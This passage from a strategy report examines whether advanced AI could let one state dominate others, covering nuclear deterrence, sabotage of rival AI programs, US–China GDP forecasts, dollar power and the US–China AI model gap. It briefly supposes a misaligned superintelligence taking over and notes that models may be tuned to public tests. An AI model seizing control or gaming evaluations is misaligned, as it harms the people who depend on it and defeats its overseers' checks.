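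3. It could provide new military capabilities. These would require production and training, and might be of little use against an opponent with nuclear weapons.
4. Misalignment or loss of control on a large scale could cripple the country that built the AI. Its rival would gain from this only if the damage stopped at the border.
5. AGI could also have political effects further downstream. If mass unemployment divided a society, for example, the country with AGI might become richer and weaker at the same time. Stokes recommends programs to cushion the effects on society for this reason.

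All of these arguments assume that people will still have to do the work of adopting AI. Edison's customers had to rebuild their factories, but an AGI might plan the new factory, order the parts and run the production line. It could also reach people through computers and phones they already own. The shortage of skilled engineers that Ding describes would matter much less if a country could run a million copies of a good AI engineer. Sytsma's simulation for RAND, in which the leader often pulled far ahead, assumes that AI can replace human labor in this way.

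The best evidence against the view that countries are slow to turn AI into economic and military power would be a country that cut the time between designing a major weapon and equipping whole units with it from ten years to a few months. A large and lasting jump in productivity growth in the leading country alone would also be evidence against it. Better scores on AI tests would be weak evidence, because a country can have excellent models and still be slow to use them.

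### What a disarming strike would need

Fearon thinks a country that turned AI into enormous wealth and military strength still couldn't dominate a rival with nuclear weapons. Before nuclear weapons existed, an attacker generally had to defeat a country's armed forces before it could do as it liked with the population. A nuclear-armed state can destroy an enemy's cities without defeating its army, so a small, poor country can deter a large, rich one. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment observed that the United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times North Korea's economic power. They still have little ability to make its government do things it strongly opposes.

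Fearon compares great-power wars before nuclear weapons to wrestling matches, in which size and strength count most. He compares nuclear crises to auctions, in which states bid by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war. The weaker state may win such a crisis if it cares more about the outcome, as it probably would if its survival were at stake.

Winter-Levy and his co-author Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, describe three ways to take away a rival's second-strike capability. An attacker could destroy all of the rival's nuclear weapons at once, disable the systems its leaders would use to order retaliation, or build defenses that stopped the remaining missiles. AI would have to make one of these methods almost perfect, or make a combination of them work.

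Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. They hide in tens of millions of square miles of ocean, and seawater blocks radar, so navies depend mainly on low-frequency sound, which the ocean distorts. Nuclear submarines are so hard to detect that they have occasionally collided with each other. AI could combine faint signals from sonar, sensors that measure how a steel hull disturbs the magnetic field, and satellites that detect surface wakes.

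But the attacker would have to find every submarine at the same moment, and a single one may carry up to 200 warheads. The defender could jam the sensors or play recordings of a submarine through underwater speakers. Fearon credits Andrew Lim with the suggestion that, if the oceans did become transparent, countries could move their missile submarines to Lake Superior, Lake Baikal or Lake Qinghai, where enemy ships couldn't follow.

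Russia and China also keep missiles on trucks, and AI is much better suited to finding these. The United States probably already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can study, and it can train software on pictures of launchers from parades in Beijing. An attacker wouldn't need a truck's exact position, because it could bombard the whole area where the truck might be with nuclear warheads, and AI could greatly reduce that area. But the defender has cheap countermeasures. It can hang netting over roads, build decoy trucks or drive the real ones faster, none of which requires AI as good as the attacker's.

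An attack on command systems would probably rely on hacking, since some command bunkers are 700 meters underground and could survive a direct nuclear hit. But cutting leaders off from their forces might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a letter that may contain the prime minister's instructions for what to do if an attack destroys the country, and Russia's "dead hand" system serves a similar purpose.

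*Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) adds that nuclear weapons can run on very old technology and that America's are not networked, so nobody can hack them directly. The systems that transmit launch orders are more exposed and may become even more so. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* describes AI as increasingly integrated with nuclear command and communications.

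Missiles are hard to intercept because they fly at about 20 times the speed of sound, reach their targets in roughly half an hour and can release decoys along with their warheads. The United States is discussing a defense system that could cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years. According to Winter-Levy, it might stop North Korea's missiles but certainly not Russia's.

A missile defense would have to be nearly perfect to stop a retaliatory strike. If 100 warheads survive a first strike and the defense stops 95% of them, five get through, enough to destroy several cities. If each interception succeeds or fails independently, the chance of stopping all 100 is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. An even chance of stopping them all would require a success rate of about 99.3% per warhead. In practice the failures wouldn't be independent, because a flaw that let one warhead through might let many through.

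A perfect missile defense would not stop a bomb that arrived some other way. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range. Fearon points out that people smuggle huge quantities of drugs across well-guarded borders, and thinks a threatened state might smuggle in small nuclear devices and hide them in advance. Goldstein and Salib suggest that a state could make an even more desperate threat, to set off its own nuclear stockpile in a remote place and cause a nuclear winter.

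The attacker's leaders would also have to trust a plan that nobody could rehearse. Lalwani imagines someone telling the president that an AI system has located all of China's nuclear weapons with 100% certainty. To act on this, the president would have to order hundreds or thousands of nuclear explosions. Fearon doesn't see how any AI could reliably estimate the chance of success when thousands of uncertain steps all have to go right.

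He may be a little too pessimistic about testing. A navy could test its sensors on its own submarines, for example, and an AI that correctly predicted the results of many such tests would deserve some trust. But the tests wouldn't reveal a countermeasure the other side had kept secret.

### How superintelligence might do it

Most of these objections rely on the defender having time to react. Winter-Levy accepts that much depends on whether the leader can turn AI into military advantage faster than threatened states can adapt, and governments do sometimes adapt slowly. For example, the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines from about the 1960s to the 1980s, because they were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters, such as those between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. The advantage never became large enough for a disarming strike.

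AI could open a much larger gap. In Situational Awareness' *The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner forecasts that superintelligence would compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. Hendrycks, quoted in The Washington Times (2025), describes two advances that could take away a country's ability to launch a nuclear second strike: a new kind of missile defense and "transparent oceans".

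SLDinfo's *AI and International Security* (2026) recounts a scenario in which AI makes progress in undersea sensing ten times faster. Seven years of research would then yield 70 years of ordinary progress, and by 2040 navies would have sensors nobody would have expected before the end of the century. The last of America's twelve planned Columbia-class missile submarines would not have made its first deployment by then. A rival with equally good AI could also speed up its work on quieter submarines, but it couldn't easily rebuild the ones already at sea.

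AI could also weaken nuclear deterrence by making missile defense cheaper. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026), Govind Pimpale argues that by the mid-2030s AI could make military hardware ten times cheaper to develop and manufacture. The $3.5 trillion missile defense would then cost $350 billion, a little over a third of annual US military spending. Decoys would become cheaper too, but Pimpale expects countries with weaker AI to struggle to build countermeasures quickly enough. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* makes the point more starkly, arguing that nuclear weapons can only delay the loss of power by a state without comparable AI.

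Improvements in attack and defense also multiply each other, so two imperfect systems could together come close to disarming a rival. Suppose a country has 600 warheads, roughly what outside analysts estimated China had in 2025. If a first strike destroyed 90% of them and missile defenses stopped 95% of the rest, three would get through on average. If AI cut the failure rate tenfold at both stages, only six warheads would survive the strike, and the chance of at least one reaching its target would be about 3%. The calculation leaves out smuggled bombs and the possibility that the percentages are wrong.

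Some strategists would value even a partial success. Winter-Levy describes a long-running dispute between scholars who think a few surviving warheads are enough to deter anyone and supporters of "damage limitation", including much of the American government, who see a huge difference between losing two cities and losing 20. If the supporters' view prevailed, AI could make leaders more willing to threaten nuclear war well before it made a disarming strike possible.

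A rival might not notice the danger. It would see a vast missile defense or a network of ocean sensors being built, but it would not see American computers getting better at analyzing data that the United States was already collecting.

The case for deterrence therefore assumes that AI won't make an attacker nearly certain of defeating several kinds of weapon at once before the defender can respond. That assumption is compatible with very powerful AI, so the case could survive even if the claim of slow conversion turned out to be wrong. Evidence against the assumption would include exercises in which a navy continuously tracked all of its own missile submarines while their crews tried to evade it, or tests in which interceptors stopped large salvos with unfamiliar decoys, though governments would probably keep such results secret.

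### What nuclear weapons don't protect

A state can lose a great deal of influence without anyone invading it. America's nuclear weapons didn't prevent Russia from invading Ukraine, because the invasion didn't threaten America's existence. Goldstein and Salib think a superpower with AGI could win proxy wars at much less risk than by attacking a nuclear rival directly. If China won the AI race, the United States could still defend its own territory, but it probably couldn't credibly threaten nuclear war over Chinese expansion in the South China Sea.

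In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this kind of superiority "subnuclear dominance", meaning a state could subdue adversaries widely without upsetting nuclear deterrence. They reserve "strategic monopoly" for an advantage that also overcame nuclear weapons and left rivals at the state's mercy. Only a strategic monopoly would count as domination in this report, though the difference might not matter much to a small country with neither nuclear weapons nor a committed ally.

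Fearon accepts that better targeting could help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. But he guesses that AI will generally favor defenders once both sides have it, because attackers have to cross open ground where sensors can find them. He also thinks hacking could discourage attacks, since commanders who suspect an enemy has penetrated their systems will be less confident that a complicated operation will work.

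He worries more about individuals and small groups, because AGI might help them make biological or chemical weapons. Power would then be divided, with no state dominant, but many people would be able to do enormous harm.

### Whether the state that is behind would attack first

Even if deterrence would hold against a finished superintelligence, it could fail earlier if a state that feared losing the race attacked its rival's AI program. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want to use this danger to keep the peace. Under their proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, states would expect any aggressive bid for sole control of superintelligence to provoke sabotage. Rivals could start with spying and covert tampering, then move to open cyberattacks, and bomb the data centers as a last resort. The three think the superpowers are already more or less in this position, because large data centers are hard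 to hide and easy to damage.

Sabotage works only if it comes in time, and a rival may not know when it has to act. Stokes notes that the arrival of AGI might not be a distinct or observable event. If capability doubled every month, a government that took two months to confirm its suspicions would face a system four times as capable as the one it first noticed.

The delay also has to be long enough to matter. Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and Iraq responded with a larger, secret nuclear program. With China six or seven months behind, an attack that set American companies back six months would bring the two countries roughly level. But the Americans would still have their research findings and any surviving copies of their models, so they might redo the lost work faster than they did it the first time.

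*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses game theory to compare the AI race with a nuclear standoff. In the nuclear case, the smallest prize that would make a first strike worthwhile is

V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

where π is the chance that the strike disarms the enemy, D is the damage from retaliation if it doesn't, and I is the cost of the attack. If D is 100 and I is 1, the prize has to be worth about 102 when the chance of success is 50%, 12 when it is 90%, and only 2 when it is 99%. A secure second strike makes π very small, so no realistic prize is large enough and both sides can safely wait.

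In the model's AI race, waiting is no longer safe, because AGI is assumed to bring absolute domination, which would leave the loser unable to retaliate. Fearon disputes that assumption. If the loser's nuclear weapons would still work, it has much less reason to strike first. It might still have a motive to do so if it feared that a misaligned superintelligence would take over, since nuclear weapons might offer little protection against that. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* lists this danger among the reasons for deterring superintelligence projects.

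Leaders' beliefs about AI may matter more than its actual capabilities. The RAND researcher Karl Mueller makes this point in the Kreps and colleagues collection. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* contains a similar reply to Fearon, that even unjustified fears of a first strike could make states quick to shoot in a crisis. Fearon largely agrees. He thinks a planned nuclear strike is unlikely but sees more danger in a crisis where each side fears the other will strike first. Precautions against a first strike carry risks too. A state that let junior officers launch missiles, in case an attack killed its leaders, would be harder to disarm but more likely to start a war by accident.

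Mueller writes that a state can discourage attacks on its AI program by protecting its data centers, laboratories and staff, by threatening to retaliate, or by reassuring its rival that losing the race would be tolerable. Protection is expensive because an attacker can choose the weakest point, and some attacks are so cheap that they may be worth trying even if they are unlikely to succeed. Retaliation requires knowing who was responsible, which may be hard after a cyberattack or an apparent accident. Threatening to damage the attacker's own AI program may not deter it either, since a state that is behind in the race has less to lose if both programs are damaged.

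The proposal by Hendrycks and his co-authors requires a country's AI program to remain vulnerable so that its rivals feel safe. But any government that expects AI to be decisive will want to protect its program as well as it can. Mueller also doubts that the United States could easily keep its AI industry vulnerable, because the industry is large, has many duplicate parts and belongs mostly to private companies.

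The United States might also attack. Stokes recommends that it run an exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. Because both countries have nuclear weapons, each has a strong reason to prefer spying or quiet sabotage to an open attack on the other's data centers.

China might also decide not to interfere at all. Mueller suggests that its leaders could be content to let the Americans reach AGI first, expecting China to make better use of it. They would then have more to gain from stealing American research than from destroying the labs that produced it.

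## Whether China's economy will overtake America's

Measured at market exchange rates, China's economy stopped catching up with America's after 2021 and seems to have started again only this year. People who expect China to lead because of its size assume that it will keep catching up.

In October the International Monetary Fund projected that the United States would produce $32.64 trillion in 2026 and China $21.55 trillion, according to Voronoi's *The $128 Trillion Global Economy* (2026). That would make China's economy 66% as large as America's. Adjusting for price differences, using purchasing power parity, reverses the order. CEPR, a left-leaning Washington think tank, cites World Bank figures for 2025 of $41.2 trillion for China and $30.8 trillion for the United States, which would make China's economy 34% larger. The two comparisons differ so much because Chinese prices average a little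 under half of American prices.

PPP figures are also uncertain, because statisticians have to price similar goods in both countries and decide, for instance, whether a hospital visit in Chengdu is as good as one in Chicago. According to ChinaFile's *Will China's Economy Be #1 by Dec. 31?* (2014), the new price data behind the 2014 headlines made the date when China was expected to overtake America about five years earlier, although the revision did not reflect any increase in China's output.

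### Why China fell back after 2021

Sources disagree about when China's GDP came closest to America's at market exchange rates. *Still Number Two* (2026), by the American investment firm DoubleLine, puts the peak in 2022, at nearly 74% of American GDP. Annual figures from FRED, a database run by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, point to 2021. China's GDP was 77% of America's that year, 70% in 2022 and 63% in 2025, based on FRED's *Nominal Gross Domestic Product for China*, converted at each year's average exchange rate, and its *Gross Domestic Product* for America. China's share of world output also peaked in 2021, at 18.5%, according to Statistics Times (2026).

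Even the 2025 figure depends on the exchange rate. China's statistics bureau announced a GDP of $20.01 trillion for that year, according to ECNS's *IMF upgrades China's growth forecast to 4.5%* (2026). That would be 65% of America's GDP, but the bureau seems to have used a rate from the end of the year, when the renminbi was stronger.

China did not fall back because it produced less. After adjusting for inflation, its economy grew by 20% between 2021 and 2025, by FRED's figures, while America's grew by 11%. Growth alone would have lifted China to 83% of America's GDP. But American prices rose by 17% over those years, as FRED's price index shows, while Chinese prices slipped slightly. The renminbi also lost about 10% of its value against the dollar, according to FRED. Multiplying the 2021 ratio by the effects of growth, prices and the exchange rate, in that order, gives the ratio for 2025:

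76.7% × 1.081 × 0.852 × 0.898 ≈ 63.4%

DoubleLine finds the same pattern from a later starting point, the 2022 peak. It calculates that growth has since added about 5.5 percentage points to the ratio of China's GDP to America's, while prices have taken away 9.8 and the currency 6.6. So a headline like Zee News' *China is not catching up with America, It is falling further behind* fairly described the two economies' value in dollars, but not how much they produced.

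Usually, when one country has much lower inflation than another, its currency gains value and offsets part of the difference. The renminbi fell instead, partly because American interest rates rose sharply in 2022 and 2023 and drew money into dollars. Together, the price and exchange rate changes made Chinese output about 24% cheaper relative to American output. If they reversed, China's economy would be back at 83% of the size of America's, even if it produced no more than it does now.

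The fall in prices still signals a real problem. The IMF (2026) describes China's private demand as lackluster and its deflationary pressures as persistent. It attributes the country's current account surplus, an estimated 3.3% of GDP in 2025, to strong exports and the cheaper currency. *Unpacking China's GDP*, from the Washington think tank project ChinaPower, reports that net exports provided 32.7% of China's growth in 2025, the largest share since 1997.

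A stronger renminbi has helped raise China's GDP in dollars in 2026. The IMF's October projection implies a rise of about 10% this year. SteelOrbis' *IMF forecasts global economic growth to slow to 3.1 percent in 2026* gives figures of 4.5% for growth and 1% for consumer inflation, which together account for a little over half of that rise. Most of the rest presumably comes from the currency.

### How long catching up would take

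If China's dollar GDP grows faster than America's by a constant rate *g* each year, the time until the two are equal is

t = ln(1/0.66) / ln(1 + g)

If China's economy grew two percentage points a year faster than America's, it would catch up in about 21 years, or around 2047. If it grew one point faster, it would take 42 years, and with three points, 14.

Forecasters who agree on growth rates can still disagree by more than a century about when China's economy will overtake America's, because the date also depends on inflation and the exchange rate. For 2027, the IMF projects growth of 4% in China and 2.3% in the United States. But it also projects inflation of 1.4% in China and 2.8% in the United States, which nearly cancels China's advantage. If those rates continued and the exchange rate never moved, China would take about 150 years to catch up, overtaking the United States in the 2170s.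 It would take about 25 years if the renminbi rose just enough to offset the difference in inflation. If the renminbi rose by a further 1% a year, it would take about 16 years, which puts the overtaking in the 2040s.

Economists have reason to expect the renminbi to rise somewhat. As a poor country becomes more productive, its wages go up, and so do the prices of haircuts and restaurant meals, which brings its price level closer to that of rich countries. This happened in Japan and South Korea. In China the process has reversed since 2021, so anyone who assumes it will resume should explain why.

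AI could change the growth rates. The table shows how many years China would need to overtake America if AI permanently added one percentage point to annual growth in one country or both.

| China's growth advantage without AI | No AI effect | AI helps America only | AI helps both | AI helps China only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 42 | never | 42 | 21 |
| 2 points | 21 | 42 | 21 | 14 |
| 3 points | 14 | 21 | 14 | 11 |

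If AI raises growth equally in both countries, both become richer but China catches up no sooner. AI's effect on the date depends on how unevenly it raises growth, and for how long. Personal computers and the internet helped to raise American productivity growth from about 1.5% a year to about 3% between 1995 and 2004, after which it slowed again. Suppose AI gave the United States an extra point of annual growth for ten years before China matched the gain. If China's economy would otherwise grow two points faster than America's each year, it would catch up in 26 years instead of 21.

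The IMF has estimated much smaller effects in the near term. In January its economists said AI could raise global activity by about 0.3% above their baseline if the productivity gains materialized, according to ECNS. They also warned that a moderate fall in technology shares, together with tighter credit, could cut global growth by about 0.4%. So far AI has probably raised American growth mainly through spending on data centers and equipment, which can stop quickly. The IMF's October forecast assumes the boom in AI demand will moderate, according to the Associated Press' *IMF Raises its Forecast for World Growth this Year* (2026).

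This arithmetic would be of little use if an intelligence explosion raised one country's growth to 30% a year, because a 34% gap in GDP would then be little more than a year's growth.

### How the forecasts have moved

Forecasters have greatly revised their estimates of when China's economy will overtake America's. The best-known predictions based on market exchange rates come from the investment bank Goldman Sachs and the Centre for Economics and Business Research (Cebr), a London consultancy.

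| Forecaster | Published | Predicted year |
|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs | 2003 | 2041 |
| Goldman Sachs | 2007 | 2027 |
| Cebr | 2020 | 2028 |
| Goldman Sachs | 2022 | about 2035 |
| Cebr | 2023 | 2037 |
| Cebr | 2024 | 2057 |
| Cebr | 2025 | 2045 |
| BRICS+ Thinking | 2026 | 2044 |

Goldman's 2003 forecast of when China's economy would overtake America's is within a few years of the latest forecasts. In between, forecasters mostly followed recent events. They brought the date forward when China was booming and the renminbi was rising, and again in 2020, when China's economy grew during the pandemic while America's shrank. They moved it back by decades after China's long lockdowns, its property slump and high American inflation.

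In its latest change, the consultancy Cebr brought forward the date when it expects China's economy to overtake America's. It says in its *World Economic League Table* that it did so mainly because it had downgraded America's long-term outlook, not because China's performance had materially improved. The United States could lose first place by growing more slowly, even if the "peak China" writers are right about China.

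Small changes in assumptions can produce these swings. UNIAN's *Росія вилетить з десятки*, a Ukrainian news report, gives Cebr's projection that American GDP will rise from $31.6 trillion in 2026 to $52.9 trillion in 2040, and Chinese GDP from $20.9 trillion to $47.9 trillion. These figures include inflation and imply annual growth of about 3.8% for America and 6.1% for China. Reducing China's growth advantage by less than one percentage point a year would move the date it overtakes America from 2045 to 2057. The growth assumed for China is also fairly optimistic, since its GDP in dollars grew by less than 2% a year from 2021 to 2025.

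The newest forecast in the table has a similar weakness. It assumes that currencies gain real value as countries grow richer, according to Reuters' *Emerging markets will overtake developed economies by 2034, report says*. Jim O'Neill, who coined the term BRIC for Brazil, Russia, India and China while at Goldman Sachs, co-wrote the forecast. He has become more cautious, or at least more precise. In October 2025 he said China was "still possibly as big as the U.S. within the next decade", according to *Economist assesses China's role in BRICS and Global South* in People's Daily, a Chinese state newspaper.

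Even if these forecasts are right, China wouldn't be far ahead. Antena 3's *Raport BRICS* cites BRICS+ Thinking's forecast that China's economy will be worth $46.9 trillion in 2050 and America's $43.6 trillion, at 2021 prices. China's lead of about 8% would be much smaller than America's lead today, which hasn't allowed America to dominate China. In 2022 Roland Rajah and Alyssa Leng of the Lowy Institute made more pessimistic assumptions, expecting Chinese growth to average 2–3% a year until 2050. They also thought China would probably become the largest economy but never gain a meaningful lead.

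China may not stay in first place for long. The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, published long-run scenarios in 2018 in which China's share of world output, measured at PPP, peaked in the 2030s while India's kept rising. Cebr expects India to have the largest economy by the end of the century.

Economists have wrongly predicted before that other countries' economies would overtake America's. In the 1961 edition of his textbook, the American economist Paul Samuelson suggested that the Soviet economy might do so between 1984 and 1997. By the 1980 edition, he had moved the dates to between 2002 and 2012. The Soviet Union had grown quickly by building factories and moving farm workers into them, but each new factory added less than the last, and the country never became good at getting more out of the workers and machines it had.

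Japan's GDP was more than 70% of America's in 1995, when the yen was very strong, and is now about 14%, based on IMF figures in Zee News. Slow growth explains only part of the decline. Japanese prices also hardly rose for a generation, and the yen eventually lost much of its value. China's prices and currency have followed a similar pattern since 2021.

In 1995, Japan's output per person was already higher than America's at market exchange rates. To overtake the United States in total GDP, Japan would have needed about twice America's output per person. China's output per person is still far below America's, and it would need to reach only about a quarter of the American level. Japan's experience is good evidence that a rising country's dollar GDP can stall for decades, but weaker evidence that China has run out of room to grow.

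### "Peak China" and its critics

Some scholars think China's power is already near its peak relative to America's. Michael Beckley, who proposed the net resources measure, and Hal Brands popularized this argument in their 2022 book *Danger Zone*. They also warned that a country that expects to decline may take risks while it is still strong.

China's population is shrinking. It had about 1.405 billion people at the end of 2025, with 7.92 million births and 11.31 million deaths that year, according to official figures in IBTimes UK's *How China's Ill-Fated One-Child Policy Could Prevent Its Economy From Ever Overtaking*. In 2045, the children born in 2025 will turn 20 and the people born in 1985, who numbered about 22 million at birth, will turn 60. China will therefore be losing well over ten million potential workers a year around the time Cebr expects its economy to overtake America's.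 If the workforce shrinks by 1% a year, output per worker has to grow by about 5% for the economy to grow by 4%.

The demographer Yi Fuxian thinks China's demographic outlook is worse than the official figures suggest. He estimates that China had fewer than 1.28 billion people in 2020, over 100 million below the official count, and that Chinese women now have about 0.8 children each. IBTimes UK notes that his numbers are disputed. If he were right about the population, China's output per person would be about a tenth higher than the official figures imply, which would put the country closer to the point where catching up gets harder.

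China invests about 40% of its GDP each year, an exceptionally high share, but this investment adds less to output than it used to. In the 2000s, when the economy was growing by around 10% a year, every four renminbi invested added one renminbi to annual output. With growth at 5%, it now takes about eight renminbi to add one. A country that already has good roads and plenty of apartments gains less from building more of them, as the Soviet Union found with factories.

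Borrowing paid for much of this investment. Chinese households, companies and governments together owe roughly three times the country's annual output, about double the proportion in 2008. Falling prices make the debt harder to carry. In 2025 China's GDP grew by 5% after inflation but by only 4% in renminbi. At that rate, borrowers can add debt worth about 12% of GDP a year without raising the ratio of debt to GDP. If GDP in renminbi were growing by 10%, as it often did before the pandemic, they could add about 30%.

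Critics of the "peak China" argument point out that people have predicted China's decline before. Gordon Chang's *The Coming Collapse of China*, published in 2001, gave the Communist government about ten years. China's GDP in renminbi is now more than twelve times its 2001 level. The economist Nicholas Lardy argued in Foreign Affairs in 2024 that talk of a peak relied too much on dollar comparisons, which inflation and interest rates had temporarily distorted. The figures since 2021 mostly support him, because China's real growth was nearly twice America's in the years when its economy was supposed to have peaked.

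The critics also have answers on population and debt. About a fifth of Chinese workers are still in farming, where they produce much less than they could in a city. Young workers have had far more schooling than those retiring. In 2025 the government began raising the retirement age, which had been 60 for men and as low as 50 for some women. Robots can also do some of the work. China owes most of its debt to its own banks, which the state largely controls. That makes a sudden crisis less likely, but if the government keeps failing companies alive, growth may be slow for years.

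Lardy's argument depends on official growth figures, which many economists distrust. ChinaPower notes that Chinese officials have often inflated economic data for political reasons. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco tries to avoid this problem by using an index of eight other indicators, but these mostly reflect industry, which has outperformed the rest of the economy. The Rhodium Group put growth in 2024 at 2.4% to 2.8%, about half the official 5%. If China had really grown by 3% a year since 2021, its total growth would be about 13%, barely more than America's 11%.

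China's GDP in dollars can be correct even if its reported growth is too high. If statisticians underestimate inflation, they will overstate real growth, but the value of output in renminbi will still be correct. If they invent output, both figures will be too high.

The evidence for a slowdown is much stronger than the evidence for a peak. China will probably not grow at 5% for much longer, and the IMF already expects 4% in 2027. But China would stop catching up in real terms only if its growth slowed to about 2% or US growth sped up. Because China's workforce is shrinking, it is more likely to stop catching up in the 2040s than in the next few years.

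### How the choice of yardstick changes the ranking

The table compares GDP with the rough version of Beckley's measure, GDP multiplied by GDP per person, for 2025, using populations of 1.405 billion and 342 million:

| Measure | China as a share of the United States |
|---|---|
| GDP at market exchange rates | 63% |
| GDP at PPP | 134% |
| GDP × GDP per person at market rates | 10% |
| GDP × GDP per person at PPP | 44% |

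Depending on the measure, China can thus appear a third stronger than the United States or a tenth as strong in the same year. It scores so low on the third measure because its smaller GDP counts against it twice and its larger population also counts against it.

China needs about twice America's GDP to equal it on Beckley's measure. At PPP, China's GDP is already 1.34 times America's, so if it grows two percentage points a year faster, it would reach that level in about 21 years. At market exchange rates, with the same growth advantage, China would need about 21 years to match America's GDP and almost 60 to equal it on Beckley's measure.

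Under this formula, if China's population fell by 10% and its GDP stayed the same, its score would rise by 11%, because fewer people would share the same output. A shrinking population would lower China's score only if output also fell, or grew more slowly than it would have otherwise.

The 10% figure is hard to reconcile with recent events. A country with a tenth of America's strength could hardly have made the United States back down over rare earths in 2025 or built the world's largest navy by number of ships. Beckley's measure is probably more useful for estimating how long each country could sustain a rivalry than for predicting who would win a particular dispute.

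Forecasts of overall power combine GDP with other measures, but they share many of the problems of GDP forecasts. In 2012 the US National Intelligence Council predicted that by 2030 Asia would have more global power than North America and Europe combined, based on GDP, population, military spending and technology investment. It also predicted that China would probably have the largest economy a few years before 2030, which now looks very unlikely at market exchange rates. The ISS African Futures projections, in which China matches or passes the United States by 2050 on some indices, also depend partly on economic growth. Any error in a GDP forecast carries over into these broader indices, where it is harder to see.

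### The dollar

If China overtook the United States in GDP, it would not automatically gain America's financial power. The dollar made up about 57% of the world's disclosed foreign exchange reserves in late 2025, and the renminbi about 2%. The dollar was also on one side of nearly nine in ten currency trades.

The dollar's role lets the American government influence companies that have no other connection to the United States. A bank in Frankfurt or Dubai needs access to American banks to make dollar payments, and the US Treasury can take that access away. When President Trump reimposed sanctions on Iran in 2018, the European Union opposed him and told European companies they didn't have to comply. Most large companies left Iran anyway because they couldn't risk losing access to dollars. America exercised power in Dahl's sense by getting European companies to do something their own governments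 didn't want.

Financial power has limits. In 2022 the United States and its allies froze about $300 billion of Russia's reserves, but Russia kept fighting in Ukraine. Using this power also gives other governments a reason to find alternatives. O'Neill told People's Daily that some countries were buying gold because they expected the dollar to become less important, and that use of the renminbi in international payments was increasing. He added that the dollar's decline was "not the end of the dollar".

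The dollar's share of reserves has fallen from about 70% in 2000, but most of what it lost went to smaller currencies, such as the Australian and Canadian dollars, rather than the renminbi. Foreign governments want reserves they can sell at any time, and China restricts how much money people can move in and out of the country. Without those restrictions, Chinese savers might send a lot of money abroad, and the government would lose much of its control over the exchange rate and the banks. Chinese leaders have so far preferred to keep that control.

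The leading reserve currency also changes slowly. The United States overtook Britain in total output in the 1870s, but the dollar didn't rival the pound as a reserve currency until the 1920s. Even if China's economy overtakes America's in 2045, as Cebr forecasts, a similar delay would keep the dollar ahead until late in this century. American policy is the likelier danger to the dollar in the meantime. Cebr's chief executive, Nina Skero, says the American government's debt is on an unsustainable path that could lead to a painful correction in financial markets.

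### Which power people expect to lead

Public opinion is more favorable to China than the market-rate figures are. When the Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries in 2025 to name the world's leading economic power, about four in ten in the typical country chose China and about as many chose the United States. In a poll for the European Council on Foreign Relations later that year, large majorities in South Africa and Brazil, and more than half of Americans, expected China's global influence to grow over the next ten years. They didn't necessarily expect China to lead, since America's influence could grow too.

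Most people who answer these polls have probably never compared GDP figures. They see Chinese cars, phones and construction companies, and news about tariffs and American politics. Polls like these have been badly wrong before. In the late 1980s, more Americans named Japan than the United States as the world's leading economic power, although Japan's economy was a little over half the size of America's.

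Expectations about China's growth can still affect other governments' decisions. A government that expects China to be the larger power in 2045 has a reason to buy Chinese telecommunications equipment now, or to avoid offending Beijing over Taiwan. China could then gain some of the influence of a leading economy decades before it became one, or without ever becoming one.

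## How long one country can keep a lead in AI

According to most forecasts, China will need decades to match America's GDP, but Chinese AI companies usually match American models within a year. America's lead is much larger in the chips and data centers that AI runs on.

*Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, a Rhodium Group study (Goujon, Reynolds et al., 2026), compares China with the G7 countries and their partners in eight layers of the AI industry. It rates the two sides as equal in AI models. The G7 side dominates semiconductors, cloud computing and digital applications, while China dominates critical raw materials and connected devices and leads in energy. American allies such as the Netherlands and South Korea hold part of the advantage in semiconductors.

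### Three months or seven

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the AI researcher Raschka (2026) measured the gap between open-weight and closed models by taking each open-weight model's score on an index of many tests and finding when a publicly available closed model first scored as high. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 64 days before Moonshot released Kimi's weights on November 4. The gap grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model comes out, so by December 3 it was 93 days. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that Moonshot had been selling access to Kimi since October 23. Counting from that date, the gap at launch was 52 days.

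The gap looks wider in hacking than in general ability. The research organization Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu, was about as good at hacking as the best closed models had been six to seven months earlier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists this October result and a May estimate of a four-month gap in general ability.

Some of the difference comes from the choice of tests. Developers can tune a model for a public test, or accidentally train it on the answers. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 tests and found that open models were four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on private ones. A model that has mostly learned to do well on familiar tests would show this pattern.

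Scores without dates can be even more misleading. When Kimi launched, it scored 55 on Artificial Analysis' main index, three points below the leader. About five weeks later, the Tom's Hardware article *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* gave its score as 47, against 65 for the new leader, Claude Fable 5.2. By then Anthropic had released a better model and Artificial Analysis had changed its tests, but Kimi hadn't become worse.

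Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. That record shows no obvious steady trend. The British government's AI Security Institute did find the gap in hacking narrowing, from 6–10 months through most of 2025 to 4–7 months (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*).

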